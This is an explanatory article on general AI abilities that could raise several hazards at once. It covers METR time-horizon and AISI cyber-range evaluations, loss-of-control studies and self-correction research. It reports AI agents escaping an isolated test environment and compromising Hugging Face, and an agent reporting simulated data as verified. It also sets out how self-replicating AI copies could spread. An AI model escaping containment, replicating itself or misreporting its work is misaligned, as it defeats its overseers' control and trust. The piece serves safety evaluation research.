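# Shared bottleneck skills: general AI abilities that could unlock several hazards at once

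## What is a shared bottleneck skill?

A shared bottleneck skill is a general ability that dangerous tasks in several fields require and that AI systems still lack or have only in part. One candidate is the ability to finish a job that takes days. Someone breaking into a company's network needs it, as does someone running a long fraud, and so would an AI system trying to keep operating after its owners had decided to switch it off. If this ability were the last thing missing in all three cases, a model that gained it could raise all three risks at about the same time, without new training in intrusion or fraud.

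AI developers mostly track such risks one field at a time. Their safety rules set capability thresholds, usually with separate ones for cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards. A shared bottleneck skill would push a model towards several of these thresholds at once.

### Agents and hazard domains

The idea mainly concerns AI agents, which are models that take actions through software tools over many steps towards a goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It explains that developers build an agent by giving a model tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and connecting these with code that lets the model plan, act, look at the result and choose the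 next step. An agent can then book a flight, for example, where a chatbot would explain how to book one. For dangerous tasks, this shifts attention from what a model knows to what it can carry out.

A hazard domain is a field in which AI could cause or enable severe harm. Four come up again and again in the literature:

- cyberattack, where models already find software flaws and write malicious code;
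- biological and chemical weapons, where the worry is expert guidance reaching people who lack training;
- fraud and other crime at scale;
- loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

The categories of hazard are not sharply separated. For example, Meta counts widespread economic damage from scams among its cyber thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include large developers such as Anthropic and Microsoft.

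### Why one missing piece can hold back a whole task

Many dangerous tasks are conjunctive, meaning that every part has to succeed. For loss of control, for example, an AI system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. Bengio and colleagues stress that it would need these abilities in combination, over long periods and in real environments. A system that was excellent at evading oversight but could not carry out long plans would fail.

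The binding constraint on a hazardous task is the one requirement that still prevents success when everything else is in place. Until it is removed, progress elsewhere changes little, so a model can improve for years at most parts of the task without the danger visibly growing. Once the model can do the last part, its earlier progress starts to add to the danger.

Actors attempting the same task can face different limiting constraints. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height and an actor's resources to a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs, such as a state's laboratories and staff or a criminal group's money and infrastructure, and AI adds some of the missing ones. AI may explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply centrifuges. The explanation therefore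 brings a novice no closer to the outcome, while it might fill a real gap for a state with a civilian nuclear industry.

### Three conditions for a shared unlock

For one skill to unlock several hazards together, three things have to be true:

1. Dangerous tasks in each domain need the skill.
2. Everything else those tasks need is already in place.
3. No person or existing tool cheaply supplies the skill.

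The first condition may seem to be met when it isn't, because what looks like one skill may be several. For example, a model that can stay on task through ten hours of programming may not be able to do so through ten hours of conversation with a suspicious bank clerk.

The domains differ most on the second condition. CSIS finds AI much further up the ladder in cyber operations than in the life sciences or nuclear weapons, because cyber operations happen entirely online and training favours skills that a computer can check, such as coding. Work in the life sciences still depends on materials and laboratories, and nuclear weapons also require fissile material and usually a state. An ability that a model uses entirely on a computer could therefore supply the last missing requirement in one field but make little difference in another.

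The third condition rules out skills that matter but are easy to hire someone for. If a fraud ring can hire someone to click through websites, a model that can do so adds little to any single fraud, though it may help a great deal with running ten thousand of them. Loss of control is different because an AI system acting against its operators starts without a human accomplice, so it must either have the skill or find someone to provide it. A skill can therefore be a bottleneck for an AI system acting alone even if it is only a minor convenience for a criminal.

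### A worked example

Suppose three tasks in different domains all depend on one general skill. Let *d* be the chance that an AI gets a task's domain-specific parts right and *s* the chance that it applies the general skill successfully. If the task requires both and the two are independent, the chance of completing it is *d* × *s*.

| Task | Domain-specific chance (*d*) | Overall chance when *s* = 0.05 | Overall chance when *s* = 0.9 |
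|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.045 |

Before the skill improves, all three tasks nearly always fail, and an observer who saw only the overall results would have trouble telling A from C. Improving the domain-specific parts hardly helps. Making A's parts perfect would raise its chance of success only from 0.04 to 0.05. When the skill rises to 0.9, every task becomes 18 times as likely to succeed. A and B then succeed more often than not, but C still fails more than 95 times in 100 because it is also missing a domain-specific part.

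The order of improvements also matters. If someone had closed C's own gap first, raising its domain-specific chance to 0.8, its overall chance would have been only 0.04, which looks harmless, but it would then have jumped to 0.72 along with A. How many hazards a skill unlocks therefore depends partly on what happened in each field beforehand.

Multiplication is a simplification that in most respects makes the jump look sharper than it is. Abilities can compensate for one another, so an agent that is good at catching its own errors can get by with weaker planning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, similarly argues that several moderate abilities may be enough when a suitable workflow combines them. Repeated attempts also raise the odds of success. A 4% chance per attempt becomes about one in three over ten independent attempts,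 so an attacker who loses little by failing may succeed long before the skill is mature. But a required ability near zero still limits everything that depends on it when it has no substitute and there is little room to retry.

### The six candidates

Six general abilities are plausible candidates:

- **Finishing long tasks** means carrying a plan through many dependent steps, typically hours or days of skilled human work.
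- **Noticing and repairing mistakes** means seeing that a step has gone wrong and recovering before the error spoils what follows.
- **Operating a computer like a person** means using screens, menus and forms that designers built for human eyes and hands.
- **Finding missing knowledge** means recognising what one does not know and getting it by searching, asking or experimenting.
- **Acting in the physical world** means getting things moved, built or tested, whether through robots, automated laboratories or hired people.
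- **Obtaining resources** means acquiring the money, accounts and computing power that a plan consumes.

None of these six skills is sinister in itself, and an assistant with all of them would be useful in an ordinary office. Developers therefore have strong commercial reasons to improve them, which is part of the difficulty.

Most of the six match weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues recorded in evidence published before December 2025. Agents could not complete multi-day projects independently or reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. Simple errors derailed them, unfamiliar interfaces confused them, and robots they directed could not do useful housework. Some of this evidence is already out of date. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation completed a long chain of dependent steps. They found a way out of their isolated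 test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw, moved from system to system and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company.

### How evaluators look for bottlenecks

Evaluators usually use the word "bottleneck" for an obstacle within a single field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a "bottleneck assessment", in which experts first study past cases to identify the barriers that keep an actor from causing severe harm. Evaluators then choose tests that approximate the ability to overcome each barrier, and calibrate the difficulty to human performance, often that of specialists. For example, if experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making biological weapons, evaluators test whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory protocols. If novices using the model still perform far below expert level, evaluators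 take this as evidence that the barrier remains.

The reasoning applies the worked example in reverse. If one necessary factor stays close to zero, the product is small whatever the other factors are. This saves work, because a developer can rule out a threat by showing that a model lacks a single essential ability, but it fails badly if the experts chose the wrong ability. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this and adds that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with next year's, or that an attacker may pair a model good at ideas with another good at execution. When experts cannot name a remaining bottleneck, developers can run a threat simulation, in which participants attempt a safe imitation of a large part of the scenario with and without the model.

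Bottlenecks can be identified using data as well as expert judgment. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) derives seven typical attack sequences from more than 12,000 real instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. To find the stages that are significantly hard for attackers, the Google DeepMind team combined detailed records of past breaches with experts' estimates of the time, effort and knowledge each stage requires. The team's main concern is that AI will make the demanding stages easy. On that view, a bottleneck is a difficulty that can decrease gradually, which fits cybercrime better than the idea of an absolute barrier.

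CSIS says evaluators should identify, in every evaluation, which bottleneck the model removes or weakens for a stated harmful outcome and a stated actor, and then record which human interventions and physical constraints remain. This is close to checking the second and third conditions directly. The Frontier Model Forum applies a similar test to new general abilities. For example, computer use may need its own assessment even in a model with unremarkable benchmark scores, but a basic version may need no extra testing if it barely expands what an adversary could already do.

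These methods still start from one threat at a time, so a bottleneck shared by several threats shows up only when someone compares the results. Attempts to measure general ability directly include a protocol that the evaluator METR published in 2024 and OpenAI's "Long-range Autonomy" category. Common benchmarks offer little help. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by the capabilities that European Union rules single out, which include both general skills, such as long-horizon planning, and specific ones, such as offensive cyber. It counted 851 questions on long-horizon planning and 277 on controlling physical systems, but only 5 on autonomy. More than 9,000 tested whether models could process several kinds of input, such as text and images.

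*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes up the problem of testing abilities separately. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that threat models link to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a model's ability to make and maintain copies of itself). Three of its authors independently rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property and would generalise beyond the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.

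Uuk and colleagues criticize existing evaluations for concentrating on alarming properties without systematically accounting for how these may rely on benign abilities such as running code, navigating a computer or searching the web. A test of deception alone will not detect that the model has since learned to operate a browser. Uuk and colleagues did not measure how large the effect of this gap is. They also declined to combine their eight ratings into one, because no validated model describes how the properties fit together.

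Two studies of autonomous replication reached different conclusions. One tested many separate subtasks and found that models fell short of what replication requires. The other tested fewer but more integrated scenarios and found evidence that models could copy themselves. Neither showed a model getting through a realistic chain of obstacles, from acquiring resources to evading detection, without human help.

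## Is finishing long tasks the missing piece in several hazards?

Getting through a long chain of obstacles is harder than getting past any one of them, largely because the chances of failure accumulate. An agent that rarely makes mistakes will still fail most of the time if a task has enough steps where it could make one. The evidence that this limits hazardous tasks is much stronger in cyber than elsewhere. In 2026 a model took over a simulated company network from start to finish, but the main measurements of long-task ability leave out biology and fraud.

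### Why small error rates defeat long tasks

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* with probability *p*^*n*. Setting *p*^*n* equal to 0.5 and solving for *n* gives the task length the agent completes half the time, *n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*). Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length it completes 80% of the time.

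| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it finish tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. When errors are rare, the length of task a model can finish half the time, counted in steps, is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slow while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

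The same relation gives a mathematical reason why one general improvement could unlock several hazards. If the improvement halves the error rate in every field, the reachable length doubles in every field. The hazards may still arrive at different times, because the tasks differ in length and the fields start from different error rates. If reachable length doubles every 3.6 months, a recent estimate for software tasks, a hazardous task ten times as long as another would come within reach about a year later, and one a hundred times as long about two years later.

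### Do agents fail at a steady rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that similar arithmetic describes real agents. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would need. The chance of success therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and three-hour tasks an eighth. If the agent's half-life *h* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

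The model predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time only on tasks about one-seventieth as long. With a half-life of 40 hours, that means tasks of about 13 hours and 35 minutes, respectively. A thief who can keep trying may accept a 50% success rate, but an AI system hiding from its operators might get only one attempt. It would need to be more reliable, so the tasks it could usefully attempt would be far shorter.

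Ord's rule accounts for much of the average pattern in early results from the evaluator METR, but it fits individual tasks badly. GPT-5 completed tasks that take an expert about 2 hours 17 minutes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Under the rule's constant failure rate, its chance of success on each of these tasks would have been between 40% and 63%. With six attempts per task, METR's usual number, only 3% to 7% of tasks would have come out all successes or all failures, compared with the two-thirds METR observed.

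Many failures therefore occur because the model cannot do something specific to the task, and length is only part of the difficulty. The equation could still work if each task had its own failure rate, but that would mean accepting that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. If an attack fails half the time through random slips, ten attempts on the same target will almost certainly include a success. But all ten will fail if the model lacks a skill the attack requires, and the attacker would do better to try ten different targets.

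### Execution without planning or knowledge

Long tasks usually demand planning and knowledge as well as persistence, so failing at one doesn't show which of the three the model lacked. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes the need for planning and knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named words from the dictionary and asked for the running total. The model only had to look up each number and add it.

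They ran this on seven open-weight models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run by turn 15. By the formula above, that corresponds to a steady accuracy of at most about 95% per step, so accuracy fell after the first step. It fell partly because the input grew longer and partly because the models tended to make more errors after seeing their own. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones in the same family, although extra knowledge could not have helped them.

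Another experiment measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six. Models that reasoned first did far better. The last column below applies the formula to their results, assuming a constant error rate.

| Model | Steps in one reply at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
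|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 handled a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though its implied accuracy per step was less than 0.2 percentage points higher. Developers have since replaced all four models, but the relation between accuracy per step and task length doesn't depend on which models are current.

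Models failed at adding numbers purely because the task was long. Since addition has nothing to do with hacking or chemistry, this is good evidence that some of the difficulty of long tasks is general, but it doesn't show how much. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and may follow a different plan that is equally good. Their scoring also gives no credit for correcting a mistake, and when a model has to compute the sum in a single reply, it can in principle split the sum into parts instead of working through it in order.

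### How METR measures time horizons

Real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and reviewers check for runs in which an agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. For each model METR fits an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

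P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value *h*, at which the model succeeds half the time, is its 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. METR doesn't count a collection of small jobs as a long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because many workers could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. The human times are for someone new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than an experienced employee does in a day.

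*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a revised set of 228 tasks, METR found that the horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

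For its latest update, published on 20 November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

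Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which works best where a computer can check the answer.

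### What survives the criticism of time horizons

The weakest part of the method is its measure of how long tasks take people. In the 228-task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. With so few long tasks, the figures for strong models became very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Analysis choices also matter more for models near the limit of what the tasks can measure. That same month, METR described a modelling mistake and said that correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

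In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into anything from about 17 to 92 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the trend by making those tasks look shorter than they are.

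Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the early part of the trend harder to interpret, but it matters less for claims about recent models, whose horizons are well beyond the flat stretch.

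Extrapolation is riskier still. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data and finds that they match the past about equally well but diverge sharply in the future. Figures for higher reliability also need caution. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that its 80% horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, because both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers. Better performance on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon.

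None of these objections overturns the evidence of fast growth on software tasks that a computer can score. It is much more doubtful that the ability carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam infers the benchmark-based horizons from a combined index of test scores rather than from METR's measurements of those models, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. Still, if real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than in the forecasts.

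The research organisation Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead its capabilities index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Rising horizons could reflect training in particular fields more than a general ability to finish long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the longer tasks in METR's earlier set were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning projects, which developers train their models to do. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, although it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, replies that these other trends have the same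 flaws, because many of the human times are guesses and developers train for those tests too. The agreement between fields is therefore weaker evidence of a shared skill than the number of trends suggests. Because METR's tasks include cybersecurity, its horizon and cyber ability would also rise together to some extent even without a shared skill.

### Cyberattack

The best test in a hazard domain comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses two kinds of evaluation. Capture-the-flag challenges test separate skills by having a model find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where a model has to link many such skills into one attack.

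One range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

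If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% completion rate would correspond to 96.3% accuracy per step and a 60% rate to 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would then have doubled the number of complete takeovers. Each version made only ten attempts, so luck may explain part of the difference. But the example shows why a model can get only halfway through an attack for a long time and then start finishing it after a modest improvement.

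The steps are probably not equally hard, though. If Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to fail at every step, then given its average of 16 steps, we would expect it to finish about two attempts in ten, but it finished none. That could be chance, or certain steps may stop a model altogether. Results on the industrial-control range, "Cooling Tower", also suggest that some steps are harder than others. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it by getting stuck in the ordinary computer-network sections, so it was not properly tested on the industrial part. The later version solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

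Individual cyber skills also improved over the same period. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. The success on the long range could therefore come from better hacking, better persistence or both. To tell these apart, we would need a cyber version of Sinha and colleagues' experiment, in which the model receives the plan and all the technical knowledge and only has to carry out the plan. AISI's results do show that whatever used to stop models from completing an attack on this kind of network no longer reliably stops them.

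AISI also estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, and the two models did so well that its existing tests could no longer measure them precisely.

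Persistence depends partly on money. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. The security firm XBOW found that a GPT-5.5 agent given more time often matched or beat Mythos Preview at lower cost. A well-funded attacker might therefore be able to complete tasks of a given length some time before a poorly funded one.

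The AISI ranges are easier than many real targets because the model starts with network access, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Staying hidden from a defender requires judging which moves are worth the risk. XBOW rated Mythos Preview excellent or good at finding flaws but only mediocre at judging whether commands were safe, noting that it could be technically right but wrong in practice. Once models are persistent enough to finish long attacks, judgment could become the main limit on their success against an alert defender.

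### Biology, fraud and autonomous replication

None of the measurements above covers a complete hazardous biology project, fraud or attempt by an AI system to replicate itself. The argument that long-task ability is a bottleneck in these areas is therefore based on what the tasks seem to require, which differs a good deal between them.

In biology, a person can often keep a months-long project going by taking notes, returning to the work each day and consulting a model for an hour at a time. How long the model can work alone then matters little, and the person's hands-on skill and access to materials are more likely to decide the outcome. Laboratory tests with novices measure how much a model helps a person, not how long an agent can work alone. That ability would matter more if an agent ran the project itself through an automated laboratory or hired staff, but METR's and AISI's results don't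 show how far current models would get.

Much fraud doesn't require long tasks in METR's sense. Sending a deceptive message to ten thousand people is a short task repeated ten thousand times, and a model with a time horizon of a few minutes could do it. The ability to finish long tasks matters more when a criminal needs to keep one victim's trust for weeks or wants an agent to run the whole operation. Success then depends on reading another person, which is more like the judgment tasks that models still do poorly on than like writing code that a computer can check. A time horizon of a working week on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model could deceive someone for a week.

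Autonomous replication is the hazard that most plausibly depends on finishing long tasks, since no person is there to keep the plan going. The evidence is indirect, because the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed did not show a model completing the whole chain of steps. The closest real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion was both a cyberattack and a failure of control, so the same ability to complete a long chain of steps contributed to two hazards. But it happened during an evaluation that OpenAI was running, and the agents had not needed to obtain the computers they ran on.

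An agent pursuing a single plan has to avoid fatal mistakes until the plan is finished, but a population of self-replicating copies can survive losing most of its members if each copy makes, on average, more than one working successor before it fails. The relevant task length is then one full cycle of copying, which includes finding a new computer, paying for it or breaking into it, and starting up there undetected. If that cycle takes a skilled person two days, a system might spread with a time horizon of a few days, even if it could never carry out a plan lasting a year.

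## How much depends on noticing and repairing mistakes?

The arithmetic for long tasks assumed that a single mistake ruins the whole task, which is rarely true of human work. A programmer makes mistakes all day and fixes most of them before they matter. An agent that does the same can finish much longer tasks without becoming more accurate at any single step. Part of the skill of noticing and repairing mistakes appears to be general, so improving it could contribute to several hazards. How much it contributes to each depends on how quickly mistakes show and whether the agent can undo them.

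### Detecting, diagnosing and undoing an error

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to detect that something is wrong, find the cause and return to a good state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent did none of these. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

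To detect the mistake, the agent would have had to notice that no answer was coming, and to diagnose it, the agent would have had to realize that it had written to the wrong person. Repairing the damage would have meant writing to the real Alex and changing the account name back. Resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the name, because the change was in the company's system.

### The arithmetic of repair

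Suppose an agent makes an error on a share *e* of its steps, and catches and undoes a share *r* of those errors without losing time or progress. Its rate of lasting errors is then *e*(1 − *r*). The table shows how this affects an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps.

| Share of errors repaired | Rate of lasting errors | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 |
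| 90% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

The length of task an agent can complete grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of its errors that it repairs. The same increase in *r* therefore matters more when *r* is already high. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the length, as does going from 0% to 50%. Weakness at any stage of repair lowers *r*. An agent that detects 90% of its errors, diagnoses 90% of those and undoes 90% of what it diagnoses repairs only 73% overall, so it can complete tasks less than four times as long as it could with no repair.

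An agent can't repair some errors, either because the step was irreversible, nothing revealed the error, or the agent noticed it only after building on it. If one error in ten can't be repaired, repairing all the others reduces the number of uncorrected errors only by a factor of ten.

Checking can also do harm. If the agent wrongly "corrects" a share *f* of its good steps, the rate of lasting errors becomes *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. If 1% of steps contain errors (*e*), 90% of those are repaired (*r*) and 1% of good steps are spoiled (*f*), the rate is 1.09%, compared with 1% without checking.

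### From failed self-correction to reasoning models

Early language models had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. GPT-3.5 could still fix some of its errors, because its accuracy rose to 84.3% when the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising answers that were already right.

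Later work traced part of the weakness to training. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in a user's message. Fourteen open-weight models that did not reason before answering were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of this gap, so the models were able to correct the error but usually didn't. Ordinary training examples seldom show anyone making a mistake and then fixing it.

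Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, so a model can make a mistake, backtrack and still earn the reward. Tsui found little or no gap in these models. He also reduced the gap by 76% in a small Llama model by training it on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics problems. This is direct evidence that the habit of self-correction carries over between subjects, as a shared bottleneck skill would have to.

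But the habit isn't enough without knowledge. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he presented these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The errors that more accurate models still make may also be harder to fix. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors while the most accurate model corrected only 16.7%. If *r* falls as *e* falls, task length will grow more slowly than the formula suggests for a fixed *r*.

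### Errors that lead to more errors

An unrepaired error can also make later errors more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. In their running-total task, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They compared this with its accuracy after an error-free history, which separated the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a long conversation.

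With a correct history, several very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, and larger models were no less vulnerable. Telling models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, because some ran out of room for text and others made new mistakes while checking. When Qwen3 models trained to reason did so before each answer, they were about as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Deleting older turns also helped, but an agent can do this only when it no longer needs the information in them.

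Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed runs from more realistic tests. They estimated that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the simple formula understates the value of repair for models prone to the effect, because fixing one error also prevents some later ones.

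### How often agents recover in practice

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs to measure repair rates. Agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in desktop and browser tasks and from 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks. By the formula, those rates would make feasible tasks about 2.2 and 1.5 times as long. Recovery typically took two or three steps, although one took 78.

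In the desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. By the formula, that difference alone would make feasible tasks 1.6 times as long. Developers have since released much stronger models, so current rates may be higher.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, but only 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Part of this difference may reflect difficulty, since only runs with at least two errors can be partly repaired. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Fixing one kind of mistake may therefore not help agents much with fixing another.

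Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their results show where repair fails but not how often it works. In 68 of 95 failed runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the run ended, but they acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In one case, an agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Even when something flagged a problem, no response fully removed it. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief.

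Going back to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. Claude made these judgements, and no human checked the full analysis. In runs where humans had labelled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the original error within one step of that label 59% of the time.

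### Adding an auditor

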